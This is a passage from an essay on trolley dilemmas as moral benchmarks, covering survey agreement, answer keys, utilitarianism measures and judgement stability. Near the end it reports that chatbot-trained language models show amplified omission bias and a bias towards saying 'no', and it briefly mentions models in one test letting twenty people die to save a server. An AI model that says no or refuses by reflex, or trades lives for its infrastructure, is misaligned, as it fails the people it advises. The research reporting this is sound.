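Nelkin and Rickless (2023), in *Non-consequentialist principles under conditions of uncertainty*, try to extend the principles to risk. They ask whether one may lead an unsuspecting person onto the main track to save the five if he would have only a small or moderate chance of being killed. They treat exposing someone to risk as a kind of harm in itself, and hold that innocent people have a right against it, which other considerations can override. A version of the doctrine of double effect could then apply to risks as well as deaths. They don't expect the wrong to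 become more serious in proportion to the risk.

Experiments suggest that people can also answer trolley-like questions about different numbers and odds. In *Trolley Problems Reimagined*, Nelkin, McKenzie and colleagues told participants about Harry, whose plan to save people from a terrorist attack will kill bystanders. Most participants were confident that Harry should kill one person to save 100 but should not kill 99 to save 100. Participants were about evenly split over killing one to save two. Someone who cared only about the number of lives would approve of all three plans, and someone who thought killing was never justified would reject them all. The responses fit threshold deontology, the view that people have a right not to be killed but a large enough benefit can override it.

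Participants were about as willing to accept a 1% chance of killing 100 people as the certain death of one. But they disliked uncertainty about the rescue. They generally favoured sacrificing four people to save five for certain, and opposed sacrificing four for a 1% chance of saving 500.

Their answers also depended on how likely the bystanders already were to die. They thought Harry should raise four bystanders' risk of dying from 0% to 25% to save two people, but should not raise it from 75% to 100%. Either change adds one expected death (4 × 0.25 = 1). They had no significant preference when they had to choose between raising the risk from 0% to 95%, which adds 3.8 expected deaths, and raising it from 95% to 100%, which adds 0.2.

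So trolley cases can include risk. But Fried could use these results as support, because Nelkin and colleagues acknowledge that current deontological theories can't explain why the last step to certain death should matter so much. Philosophers developed those theories largely using cases where the outcome is certain. Harry's bystanders are also a definite group affected by a single plan, unlike the future victims of a speed limit. Adding risk to a benchmark would make it more realistic, but would make the answer key even harder to write.

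Virtue ethicists, who ask what a person of good character would do, have a different complaint. Liezl van Zyl argues in *Virtue ethics and the trolley problem* (2023) that the trolley cases test character badly because they give a virtuous person little chance to act differently from anyone else. In a 2022 article in *Dialogue*, van Zyl recommended starting with a more realistic emergency in which nobody has listed the options. A bystander would then have to think quickly even to realise that he could turn the trolley. A virtuous person might turn it to save the five, or hold back to avoid harming the one. It would not occur to a virtuous person on the footbridge to use someone as a "trolleystop".

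Van Zyl still supports the usual verdicts on both cases, so she accepts that they have right answers. She objects that the two-option format supplies options that respondents would otherwise have to think of themselves. Someone who would never have thought of pushing the man gets the same mark as someone who was tempted to push him and decided against it.

### How far people agree

A more modest version of LaCroix's objection doesn't depend on the nature of ethics. If thoughtful people disagree about a case, a designer who picks one answer as correct penalises everyone who holds a different view. A case on which they all agree is hardly a dilemma, and answering it correctly isn't much of an achievement. To judge how serious this problem is, we need to know how much people agree.

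People agree most about the cases philosophers usually start from. *On the Equivalence of Trolleys and Transplants* (Nye, 2014) cites John Mikhail's finding that 90% of a diverse group thought it permissible to divert the trolley and 92% thought it wrong to perform the transplant.

Philosophers seem more divided. In *Philosophers on Philosophy*, Bourget and Chalmers (2023) report an online survey from late 2020 that asked what one ought to do in the switch and footbridge cases. Of the 7,685 philosophers invited, 1,785 (23%) completed it. The figures for each answer include both those who accepted it and those who leaned towards it.

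| | Act | Don't act | Other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch case | 63.4% | 13.3% | 23.4% |
| Footbridge case | 22.0% | 56.0% | 22.0% |

The survey's website, PhilPeople, also shows how 1,401 respondents answered both questions. Of these, 690 accepted turning the trolley but rejected pushing the man, 370 accepted both, 334 rejected both, and seven accepted only the push. So only about half gave the pair of verdicts that a solution to the trolley problem is meant to explain.

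The wording may account for some of the difference from Mikhail's results. His participants judged what is permissible, while the philosophers had to say what one ought to do. Someone who thinks the bystander may turn the trolley but doesn't have to would answer yes to Mikhail's question but have no obvious answer to the philosophers' question. Sixty-three philosophers wrote in an alternative view on the switch case, and nine of them used the word "permissible" or a misspelling of it. On the footbridge case, according to PhilPeople, nine of the 55 who wrote in an alternative used the word "jump", presumably because they thought the person on the bridge should consider jumping.

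The survey is also relevant to LaCroix and Luccioni's argument about realism. About 62% of respondents accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26% towards anti-realism, but only 6% said there was no fact of the matter about the switch case, so most anti-realists must have given some other answer. People who doubt that moral facts exist can still have opinions about the case, although they may not think that everyone who disagrees is mistaken.

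Cross-cultural studies have found more agreement about how the cases compare than about what to do in each one. The 42-country study, which drew on 70,000 visitors to the Moral Machine website answering in ten languages, found the same ranking of the switch, loop and footbridge cases in every country. But the countries differed considerably in how willing people were to sacrifice the one person.

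Bago and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgments in the trolley dilemma*, tested participants in 45 countries. Personal force made a sacrifice less acceptable in the Western, Eastern and Southern groups. In the Western group, its effect also depended on whether the death was a means of saving the others, as it did for Christensen's Spanish students. The evidence for this dependence was inconclusive in the other two groups.

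Natalie Gold reviews the cross-cultural research in a chapter of Lillehammer's collection and thinks the evidence is limited and mixed. She accepts that some cultures could have a better grasp of moral facts than others, but she is more inclined to take the differences between cultures as evidence for constructivism, the view that people make moral truths rather than discover them.

A benchmark designer could therefore rely on near-consensus for a few items. Most people think the bystander may turn the trolley and the surgeon may not operate, and people everywhere find pushing the man less acceptable than turning the trolley. People agree much less on whether to push the man at all, whether turning the trolley is a duty, and how many lives would justify a killing. The Moral Machine's choices between women and men, or between fit and unfit people, are also contested.

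Even a near-consensus can be wrong. Nye thinks one of the two majorities Mikhail found must be mistaken. If saving five people could justify killing one as a side effect, it would seem to justify driving over someone to reach five others who are drowning. Nye finds this about as abhorrent as the transplant. He turns the trolley case into the transplant case through eleven changes and argues that none of them matters morally. If he is right, a model that gives the majority answer in both cases gets one of them wrong.

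### From "most people say" to "it is right"

When designers use the majority's answers as the answer key, they infer what is right from what people say. LaCroix and Luccioni call this the error of deriving an "ought" from an "is". The inference needs a further premise, which designers should state and defend.

One possible premise is that majorities are reliable. If each person is more likely to be right than wrong, and people make their mistakes independently, a large majority is strong evidence. But mistakes about trolley cases may not be independent. Bago and colleagues found that personal force influences people in every region they studied. If personal force is morally irrelevant, as Greene believes, asking another 10,000 people will mostly repeat the same mistake. Nye adds that fitting our intuitions can't be enough to justify a theory, because a racist could defend racism in the same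 way.

Another possible premise is that the public should decide how self-driving cars behave on public roads, whether or not its choices are morally correct. This is a reasonable democratic argument for consulting people, but it supports calling a car's behaviour publicly acceptable rather than ethical. It could also require cars to spare executives over homeless people, as the Moral Machine's players tended to do.

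Both arguments also depend on whose answers the designers collect. Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models*, reviewed 45 datasets and traced most of them back to three earlier collections, whose creators relied mainly on Reddit and crowd workers. Reddit's users are disproportionately young men in North America, so a score based on their judgements is weak evidence of agreement with people in general. For three of the 45 datasets, Clausen and colleagues could not tell whether the data were meant to describe people's moral judgements or to specify which judgements were correct.

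### Five possible answer keys

A designer could choose the key in at least five ways. Each would give a high score a different meaning.

| Standard | What earns a high score | What a high score would show |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Giving the group's most common answer | The model sides with most of that group |
| Full distribution | Giving each answer as often as the group does | The model reproduces the group's divisions |
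| Expert opinion | Giving the answer most specialists favour | The model sides with most of those specialists |
| A chosen theory | Giving the answer the theory implies | The model's choices fit that theory |
| Range of reasonable answers | Giving any answer that a defensible view supports | The model avoids clear mistakes |

Scoring by majority vote is simple, but it ignores how divided people are. A 51% majority and a 92% majority produce the same answer key, so a model loses as many points for giving an answer that nearly half of people share as for approving of the transplant. A designer could avoid this by using only items with large majorities, but the test would then be short, and many models might pass it.

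Scoring against the full distribution preserves the disagreement, which suits a model that stands in for survey respondents but not one that gives advice. To match Mikhail's figures perfectly, a model would have to approve of the transplant 8% of the time, which would be unacceptable in medical advice.

Experts have thought about the cases for longer, and their answers can differ from the public's. The philosopher Patrick Lin told Scientific American, in *Survey Polls the World*, that letting someone die is a lesser evil than killing. The article adds that many moral philosophers distinguish more sharply between action and inaction than the Moral Machine's players did. But experts also disagree with one another, and only about half of the 1,401 philosophers would get full marks on a two-question test scored against their own majority's answers. Their opinions also change over time. In comparable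 groups of departments, the share who would leave the trolley alone rose from 7.6% in 2009 to 11.9% in 2020. Bourget and Chalmers surveyed philosophers in every field, so many of the respondents were not specialists in ethics.

A chosen moral theory gives the clearest answer key, provided the theory is precise enough to settle each case. *CORDA* takes a similar approach, scoring models against a stated order of moral priorities on dilemmas that include the transplant, an overcrowded lifeboat, and a choice between rescuing a human and a robot. LaCroix's objection has little force here, because the correct answer follows from rules that the tester has made explicit. But a high score doesn't show that the rules are good. A model could get full marks under a simple utilitarian key by choosing to kill the healthy patient. Philosophers don't agree on a theory that testers could use instead. Of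 those surveyed, 37% favoured virtue ethics, 32% deontology and 31% consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, and some chose more than one.

The fifth option is to accept every answer that has a reasonable defence and mark only the rest as wrong. This works best with pairs of cases. A utilitarian would both turn the trolley and push the man, a follower of the doctrine of double effect could turn it but not push, and someone who rejects all killing would do neither. None of these views supports pushing the man but refusing to turn the trolley, a combination that only seven of the 1,401 philosophers accepted. A model that gives this combination has probably made a mistake, and we can say so without deciding which of the other three is right. We can say the same of the models that let twenty people die to save a server in Landes's test.

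This is the best reply to the claim that trolley cases have no right answer, because a test can identify wrong answers even if nobody knows the right one. It can also give credit for an honest "I don't know", which standard classification tests don't do, as LaCroix and Luccioni point out. About 8% of the philosophers said they were undecided about the switch case. But such a test can't rank models that all stay within the accepted range, and somebody still has to decide where the range ends. A designer as sure as Foot that a scarce drug should go to five patients rather than one would have marked Anscombe wrong.

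## What a willingness to sacrifice one person measures

Sacrificial dilemmas have no agreed correct answers, so some psychologists have counted utilitarian responses as correct and refusals as errors. Even then, a test is informative about a person only if the answers reflect the trait it is meant to measure, a property psychologists call construct validity. For sacrificial dilemmas, that trait is usually concern for the greater good. Researchers assume that someone who would push the large man wants as many people as possible to survive.

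### Greene's argument from personal force

Greene thinks utilitarian responses to the footbridge case are better supported than refusals, because the refusals depend on personal force, which he considers morally irrelevant. He made this argument in *Notes on “The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience” by Selim Berker* (2010), an unpublished reply to a critic that he labelled a work in progress. The argument relies on a 2009 experiment in which his team gave different versions of the footbridge case to separate groups of people.

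| How the agent gets the man onto the track | Participants who found it acceptable |
|---|---|
| Pushes him by hand | 31% |
| Pushes him with a pole | 33% |
| Opens a trap door with a switch on the bridge | 59% |
| Opens a trap door with a switch elsewhere | 63% |

Dropping the man through a trap door instead of pushing him nearly doubled approval. Pushing him with a pole made no significant difference, and neither did moving the switch that opens the trap door. The man's body stops the trolley in all four versions, so the doctrine of double effect can't explain the gap. Some participants doubted that the plan would work, but their doubts explained only about a tenth of the difference between the ordinary switch and footbridge cases. Greene (2016) calls this research an approximate descriptive solution to the trolley problem, meaning that it explains why people judge as they do.

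To reach a moral conclusion, Greene adds the premise that personal force makes no difference to whether such an act is acceptable. He concludes that people's verdicts on trolley cases are "at least somewhat unreliable". He compares this to research on juries. If psychologists found that a defendant's race affected juries' decisions in capital cases, this would show that the decisions were unfair only given the premise that race ought to be irrelevant. But nearly everyone accepts that premise, and without the research we might not know that juries were taking race into account.

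Many participants also seem to accept Greene's premise. Cushman and Greene (2011) report that people who recognise the role of force in their own judgements often reject it as morally irrelevant. One participant wrote, "I guess I was fooled by the line-pulling", explaining that it had seemed more passive. He apparently thought he had been too lenient about the indirect killing, not too harsh about the push.

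His comment points to a gap in the argument. If personal force is irrelevant, the push and the trap door deserve the same verdict, but the experiment doesn't establish which one. People could become consistent by accepting the push or by rejecting the trap door. Kamm, who thinks that tipping a man off a bridge by pressing a button is as bad as the transplant, would reject both actions.

Greene therefore needs a reason to trust the utilitarian responses more. He argues that committed utilitarians count the deaths and ignore everything else, so personal force can't mislead them. He also argues, as Dale (2020) explains in *Neurons and normativity*, that we should trust conscious reasoning over automatic emotion when a problem is unfamiliar. In Greene's view, it would take a "cognitive miracle" for quick reactions to work well on problems we have had no chance to learn from. Dale criticises this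 notion of unfamiliarity, and it isn't obvious how to apply it to the footbridge case, because runaway trolleys are rare but people have long experience of pushing one another.

### Berker's reply

Greene's early work linked refusals with activity in brain areas involved in emotion. Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, argues that this link doesn't show which responses to trust. To conclude that emotional judgements are less reliable, we would already have to know that they tend to be morally mistaken, and some philosophers think that emotions help us see what is right. Berker considers the argument from irrelevant factors more promising, but points out that it depends on a moral premise that Greene reaches "from the armchair", and that brain data can't supply. Given that premise, the argument works just as well without the brain data or any reference to emotion.

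Greene agrees that no scan could establish the moral premise, and says that scans were never essential to his case. But he argues that science can still matter to an argument that needs a moral premise, as it does in the argument about juries. He is right about the behavioural experiments, because nobody could have discovered by reflection alone that a trap door nearly doubles approval. But Berker is right that the argument about personal force would be just as strong without brain scans.

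Berker doubts that a distinction as crude as the one between killing with bare hands and killing from a distance explains people's refusals. He doesn't claim that the first is worse. The experiment didn't include a version in which the agent forces the man off the bridge at knifepoint, for instance, or tricks him into stepping backwards. If people condemned these acts as strongly as the push, they would be reacting to something other than muscular force, and we would have to ask whether that other factor mattered. Greene replies that he claimed personal force has an effect of its own, not that it is the only influence.

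Berker adds that a critic can bring the same charge against utilitarian judgements. They may overlook something relevant, such as the fact that the one and the five are separate people. Greene's claim that utilitarians look only at the number of deaths doesn't answer this charge. Looking only at that number is an advantage if nothing else matters, but the two sides disagree about whether anything else does.

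Greene's defence also applies only to people who accept the sacrifice because it saves more lives. Someone who would open the trap door but wouldn't push the man gives a utilitarian response to the first case, but that response depends on personal force as much as any refusal does. So we need to know why people accept the sacrifice.

### Callousness and calculation

In *The mismeasure of morals*, Bartels and Pizarro (2011) studied what kind of people accept sacrificing one person to save others. They gave 208 undergraduates 14 sacrificial dilemmas, including the switch, footbridge and transplant cases, and three personality questionnaires. One measured psychopathic traits such as callousness and thrill-seeking, with items like "I like to see fist-fights". Another measured Machiavellianism, a cynical and manipulative attitude towards other people. The third measured a sense that life is meaningless.

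Students who scored higher on any of the three were more willing to sacrifice someone. The correlation was 0.38 for psychopathy, so psychopathy scores accounted for about 14% of the variation in students' willingness (0.38² ≈ 0.14). All three correlations remained significant when the researchers controlled for gender and for a tendency to give socially desirable answers, and when they included only the seven dilemmas that a panel of philosophers had judged to be real conflicts between utilitarianism and deontology.

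In nine of the 14 dilemmas, the respondent will die along with the others unless someone is sacrificed. For example, the captain of a damaged submarine can shoot an injured crewman so that the oxygen lasts for everyone else. A selfish captain has an obvious reason to shoot. Bartels and Pizarro published the correlations for each dilemma, so we can average them separately for the dilemmas that threaten the respondent's life and those that don't.

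| Trait | Correlation with overall willingness | Average for the nine dilemmas where the respondent is in danger | Average for the five where the respondent is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Machiavellianism | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Sense that life is meaningless | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

The averages are lower than the overall figures partly because a single answer is a noisier measure than 14 answers combined. The comparison is rough, since only five dilemmas leave the respondent safe, but it suggests that self-preservation explains part of the result. It doesn't explain all of it, because students with more psychopathic traits were also more willing to push the man off the footbridge (0.20) and to perform the transplant (0.22).

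Bartels and Pizarro conclude that people can accept a sacrifice because they care about the welfare of others or because killing bothers them less, and that the dilemmas don't distinguish between these reasons. Earlier studies had found that people with better working memory also accept more sacrifices, so callousness can't be the only explanation. But a tester who counts utilitarian responses as correct would give full marks even to someone who chose them because he liked the idea of killing.

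The philosopher Tyler Paytas questioned the methods and data of Bartels and Pizarro's study in *Sometimes Psychopaths get it Right* (2014). He also argued that we shouldn't distrust utilitarian verdicts even if antisocial people are the most likely to give them. Bartels and Pizarro had themselves written that the character of a theory's supporters can't show whether the theory is true. This reasoning defends the verdict, but it doesn't support using the verdict as evidence that someone judges well.

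The association is also less settled than the study suggests. Several earlier studies of psychiatric patients and criminal offenders had found no reliable link between psychopathy and utilitarian responses. Bartels and Pizarro suggest that these participants may have tried to look normal in case their answers affected their treatment or imprisonment. That is plausible, but they didn't test it.

### Two parts of utilitarianism

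Willingness to harm one person to save five is only part of utilitarianism. *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (Kahane, Everett and colleagues, 2018) divides the theory into two parts. Instrumental harm is the willingness to harm innocent people when this leads to a better result. Impartial beneficence is equal concern for everyone's well-being, including that of strangers in distant countries, even when this requires great personal sacrifice. The paper treats impartial beneficence as the core of utilitarianism, but the trolley cases test only instrumental harm.

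In a 2015 study, members of the same group had compared people's responses to sacrificial dilemmas with several signs of impartial concern, including willingness to give money to people in poor countries, refusal to favour compatriots over foreigners, and identification with the whole of humanity. The relationship was absent or negative, and controlling for antisocial traits didn't make it positive. According to *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, people who accepted more sacrifices were no more likely to approve of lying for the greater good. So accepting a sacrifice doesn't seem to indicate even a general readiness to break moral rules when doing so would help.

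Kahane and colleagues developed the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale to measure the two parts separately. Respondents rate their agreement with nine statements from 1 to 7. Four statements concern instrumental harm. One, as worded in *Moral responses to the COVID-19 crisis*, is that it is permissible to torture an innocent person to prevent a bomb from killing hundreds. The other five concern impartial beneficence. One is that we are morally required to give up a leg if that is the only way to save someone's life in an emergency.

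Among lay people, scores on the two parts were independent. People with more empathic concern and more concern for future generations scored higher on beneficence but lower on harm. People with more psychopathic traits scored higher on harm, and more religious people scored higher on beneficence. Among moral philosophers, however, scores on the two parts were closely associated, perhaps because philosophers who adopt utilitarianism accept both parts of it. If so, a judgement about the footbridge case is better evidence of utilitarianism in a philosopher than in a lay person.

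Greene responds to such criticism by saying that the dilemmas are tools for studying conflicting psychological processes, as Simpson (2024) notes in *Cognitive Reflection Drives Utilitarian Judgment in Self-Sacrificial and Other-Sacrificial Dilemmas*. Greene uses the label "utilitarian" to describe only the answer. His chapter in Lillehammer's collection discusses the misunderstandings that can arise when people translate psychological findings into philosophers' labels. His defence of the experiments is fair, but if the label doesn't describe a respondent's reasons, we can't use it to infer that the respondent cares about the greater good.

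### Separating concern for outcomes from aversion to harm

Process dissociation, which Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski applied to moral dilemmas in 2013, estimates the reasons behind people's choices from a larger set of answers. Researchers combine ordinary sacrificial dilemmas with others in which the harm outweighs the benefit, such as pushing the large man off the bridge to save five parked bicycles. Someone who cares only about outcomes will push him to save people but not bicycles, while someone who is averse to harming people will refuse both times.

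The method estimates two probabilities for each respondent. U is the probability that outcomes decide the answer. D is the probability that aversion to harm decides it when outcomes don't. If neither does, the model assumes that the respondent accepts the harm. This gives two equations:

rate of rejecting harm that does not maximise welfare = U + (1 − U)D

rate of rejecting harm that does maximise welfare = (1 − U)D

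In the bicycle case, concern for outcomes and aversion to harm both lead to rejection, so both appear in the first equation. In an ordinary sacrifice, only aversion to harm leads to rejection. Subtracting the second rejection rate from the first gives U, and dividing the second rate by (1 − U) gives D. The table shows these calculations for three invented respondents.

| Respondent | Rejects ordinary sacrifices | Rejects harms with no net benefit | U | D |
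|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50% | 80% | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| Ben | 50% | 55% | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| Carl | 20% | 25% | 0.05 | 0.21 |

Ana and Ben would get the same score on a trolley test, because both reject half of the ordinary sacrifices. But Ana is much more likely to reject a harm when it does no good (U = 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30), while Ben rejects pointless harms only slightly more often than ordinary sacrifices (U = 0.55 − 0.50 = 0.05). Ana is also more averse to harming people, so her trolley answers don't show her greater concern for outcomes. Carl would look like the most utilitarian of the three, since he accepts 80% of the ordinary sacrifices. But he also accepts 75% of the pointless harms, so his U is 0.05, the same as Ben's.

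People with antisocial traits tend to be more willing to sacrifice one person to save others. According to *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, this is probably because they are less averse to causing harm, not because they care more about saving lives.

Other evidence suggests that U reflects something morally significant. Simpson used process dissociation in four studies with 1,418 participants. Participants with a higher U tended to do better on a test of cognitive reflection, which uses questions with tempting wrong answers. Instructions to rely on reason also raised U. In two of the studies, participants with a higher U gave more of their own money to a shared fund in a public goods game. These results support Greene's view, because they suggest that some people accept sacrifices after reasoning about the outcome and are not simply selfish.

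Even so, a high U isn't the same as impartial beneficence. *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* points out that preferring five survivors to one requires no self-sacrifice and no concern for distant strangers. It found that accepting sacrifices is unrelated to impartial concern. This is compatible with Simpson's finding, because *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* used people's overall willingness to sacrifice, while Simpson separated out U. Caring about how many people survive might make people more cooperative without making them willing to give up a leg to save someone.

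### Refusing to harm or preferring to do nothing

In nearly all sacrificial dilemmas, refusing to cause harm means doing nothing. A respondent with a high D might therefore object to harming people or might prefer not to intervene. *Beyond Trolleyology* suggests a variant of the footbridge case that separates these two explanations. A man is about to fall off the bridge, and his body will stop the trolley and save the five unless you grab his arm. Someone who thinks you must protect him will grab it, while someone who prefers to do nothing will let him fall.

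Gawronski and colleagues built this kind of contrast into their 2017 CNI model, which estimates sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N) and a general preference for inaction (I). The model uses four versions of each story. In one story, you run a hospital where a student volunteer has caught a contagious virus. You can give her a drug that will stop the virus from spreading but kill her, or send her home for treatment that will save her but may spread the virus. The researchers also vary how dangerous the virus is to others.

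| Proposed act | Effect of the virus on others | Probability of acting |
|---|---|---|
| Give her the fatal drug | Kills children and old people | C + R |
| Give her the fatal drug | Causes stomach cramps | R |
| Send her home | Causes stomach cramps | C + (1 − C)N + R |
| Send her home | Kills children and old people | (1 − C)N + R |

R, the probability that neither consequences nor norms decide the answer and the respondent acts anyway, equals (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I). Changing the danger of the virus changes the probability of acting by C, and changing the act from killing the student to saving her changes it by (1 − C)N. An I above 0.5 indicates a preference for doing nothing. When American participants answered such dilemmas twice, a month apart, their C and N scores were fairly stable, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.84. The correlation for I was only 0.41, so it is a less dependable measure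 of an individual.

Baron and Goodwin criticised the CNI model in 2020, and Gawronski, Conway and colleagues replied that year in *On the validity of the CNI model of moral decision-making*. Baron and Goodwin argued that reluctance to act is one explanation of deontological responses, not an alternative to them. They also argued that the norm against killing is stronger than the norm in favour of saving, so researchers can't swap one for the other and keep everything else equal. When they asked participants which response a moral rule favoured, many gave a different answer from the one the model assumes.

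Gawronski and colleagues accepted that some of their labels were misleading, because a person who always does nothing may be following the norm "first, do no harm". But they maintained that this pattern differs from obeying both the norm against killing and the norm in favour of saving. They replied that the CNI model can detect unequal norms, and that it describes patterns of answers without assuming what mental process produced them. They also objected that Baron and Goodwin had not used the model in their reanalyses of the data.

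The first criticism still limits what we can conclude about an individual. Someone who agrees with Foot that the duty not to injure is stricter than the duty to help might refuse to give the student the fatal drug, and might also refuse to send her home, since that would endanger others. Under the model, this person would count as preferring inaction, even though they had applied a moral principle consistently.

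### Language models on the Oxford scale

*The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues, 2025) gave the Oxford scale to 15 language models from 2023–24, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. Each model rated the nine statements ten times under each of six versions of the instructions, some with the scale reversed, giving 540 answers per model. The paper compared their ratings with those of 282 people, most of whom had attended college, from Kahane and colleagues' research. These people averaged 3.65 for impartial beneficence and 3.31 for instrumental harm. An earlier study of 15,420 people in ten Latin American countries found similar averages of 3.88 and 3.38.

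Marraffini and colleagues concluded that most models strongly favour impartial beneficence and reject instrumental harm. The table shows how many models differed from the human averages on each part.

| Compared with people | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly higher | 10 models | 1 model |
| No significant difference | 2 models | 1 model |
| Significantly lower | 2 models | 9 models |
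| Too inconsistent to score | 1 model | 4 models |

Each half of the conclusion is true of most models, but only five of the 15 scored both significantly higher than people on beneficence and significantly lower on harm. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro were below the human average on both. The larger models generally scored lower on beneficence and were closer to people. Developers have since replaced all 15 models, so the results don't show whether current ones follow the same pattern.

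The significance tests also make the results look more general than they are. Each model's 240 answers about harm concern the same four statements, so they are better evidence of how it responds to those statements than of its attitude to harm in general. To address this, the researchers used GPT-4 to write new statements, had three experts on utilitarianism check them, and kept 90. The nine models they tested on these gave similar average scores, so the original wording is less likely to have produced the pattern.

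The results show that a single utilitarian score would misdescribe some models. A model that rejects instrumental harm would look opposed to utilitarianism on a trolley benchmark, even if it endorsed impartial beneficence more strongly than most people.

But a high beneficence score doesn't show that a model is altruistic. When a person agrees that we must give up a leg to save a stranger, she accepts a demand on herself. A model has no leg or savings to lose, so it can agree with every such statement without accepting any demand on itself. Kahane and colleagues could also check people's scores against their empathy and their concern for future generations, but the benchmark has no comparable check for models.

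The low harm scores are ambiguous too. The harm statements mention torture, political oppression and the deaths of innocent people, and a model trained to avoid endorsing violence might reject them because of the topic. Testers could check this by adding harms with no benefit, as in process dissociation. If a model rejected 90% of the harms that save lives and 95% of those that save nobody, its U would be only 0.05, and its rejections would be very weak evidence of how it weighs one life against five.

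## Whether answers hold steady when irrelevant details change

Researchers use process dissociation and the CNI model to infer people's reasons from differences between their answers. Those differences mean little if the same person would have answered differently a week later or under a different wording. A measure is reliable if it gives much the same result whenever nothing relevant has changed. Someone who approves of turning the trolley under one wording and condemns it under another may still have a settled view of the case, but we cannot tell what it is from either answer alone.

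Deciding which changes are irrelevant takes some moral judgement. Changing the order of the options clearly makes no moral difference, but replacing a stranger on the track with the respondent's child might.

### Wording and order

Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of Wording and Framing Effects on Moral Intuitions*, gave students trolley dilemmas in two wordings. One mentioned that one person would die as a result of the act, and the other that five would be saved. Students were more willing to agree with the act when the wording mentioned the rescue, even though the act and the number of deaths were the same. Christensen and colleagues put both "kill" and "save" in their dilemmas for this reason.

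Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, showed moral dilemmas in different orders to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. Participants tended to judge the switch and footbridge cases more alike if they saw the footbridge case first. The order effects were about as large among the philosophers as in the other two groups, though we might expect philosophers to resist such effects because they know the cases well.

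Some effects of order could be sensible, because someone who has just refused to push the man may notice that turning the trolley also kills somebody. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman also asked about general principles, including the doctrine of double effect, after everyone had read the same cases. By then everyone could have learnt the same things from the cases, yet the order still influenced which principles the philosophers endorsed.

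In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), the same researchers made some participants wait and encouraged them to consider other ways of describing the case, but this didn't reduce the effects. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion were no less susceptible. The effects are differences between groups, so they don't show that every philosopher's verdict depended on the order. But a benchmark designer who used experts' answers as the key could get a different key by changing the order of the questions.

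### The same person a week later

Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, asked people to judge the same six dilemmas three times, with six to eight days between sessions. In one dilemma, similar to the switch case, someone can divert poisonous gas from a room with five workers to a room with one. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it". Rehren changed the characters' names each time so that people would be less likely to remember the stories. Of the 461 people who started, 241 finished all three sessions and passed the attention checks.

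| Dilemma | Changed their rating between sessions 1 and 2 | Switched sides between sessions 1 and 2 | Switched sides between sessions 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 56% | 20% | 16% |
| Footbridge | 44% | 11% | 7% |
| Transplant | 28% | 6% | 6% |
| Average of all six | 48% | 14% | 12% |

About one answer in seven moved to the other side of the scale within a week or so, although some may have moved only from 3 to 5. The transplant judgements were the steadiest. The gas story had the most reversals, which is surprising because most people are supposed to find the switch case easy.

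Rehren concludes that reasons can't easily explain why people changed their answers. If people had changed their minds for good reasons, the changes should usually have lasted, but the odds of switching sides between the second and third sessions were about 7.6 times higher for people who had already switched once. People who scored higher on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking also didn't switch more often. Many of those who switched may have been close to undecided, so small fluctuations moved them back and forth across the midpoint.

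Rehren also concludes that judgements about dilemmas are about as stable as other moral judgements. In an earlier survey, between 13% and 20% of people switched sides on ordinary moral statements, such as whether it is wrong for rich children to inherit a lot of money. But that survey left two and a half years between the first two rounds, while people switched sides on the dilemmas at a similar rate in about a week. The correlations between sessions support the conclusion better. They averaged 0.67 for the dilemmas after a week, and ranged from 0.46 to 0.87 for various groups of moral statements after about a month.

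### Dilemmas in a foreign language

Several experiments found that people give more utilitarian responses when they read a dilemma in a foreign language. *Does foreign language alter moral judgments?* (Nadarevic, Klein and Dierolf, 2021) cites a pooled analysis in which the effect was moderate for the footbridge case (0.52 standard deviations) and close to zero for the switch case (0.11). One explanation, based on Greene's dual-process theory, is that a foreign language provokes less emotion. Another is that it brings moral norms to mind less easily.

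Nadarevic and her colleagues then ran two studies, registering their predictions in advance. They gave German speakers dilemmas in German or English and did not find the effect in either study. They concluded that any effect must be small or fragile, but their first study had only 64 participants, too few to rule out an effect of the earlier size in the footbridge case alone.

Other researchers used process dissociation and found that reading in a foreign language reduced both people's aversion to harm and their concern for outcomes. Nadarevic and colleagues point out that this could happen if some participants struggled to understand the stories and answered partly at random. In that case, the effect would reflect reading comprehension rather than moral judgement.

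### Doing nothing and saying "no"

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by doing nothing. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found a stronger omission bias in language models than in people. Its first study compared the models with a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, and the 22 scenarios included whistleblowing, assisted suicide and saving water in a drought, according to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025).

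404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone who hates a job that helps a lot of people. In such choices, people took the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before.

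The second and third studies, with 474 and 491 human participants, found that most of the models were also biased towards the word "no". The third used everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The researchers asked both about doing something and about not doing it, so that "yes" to one question meant the same as "no" to the other. On average, people's answers differed by 4.6 percentage points between the two forms, while the four models' answers differed by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

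To find the source of these biases, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version trained to be a chatbot had both biases, but the version without this extra training did not, and neither did one trained on data from psychology experiments. This suggests that chatbot training causes the biases, at least in this model.

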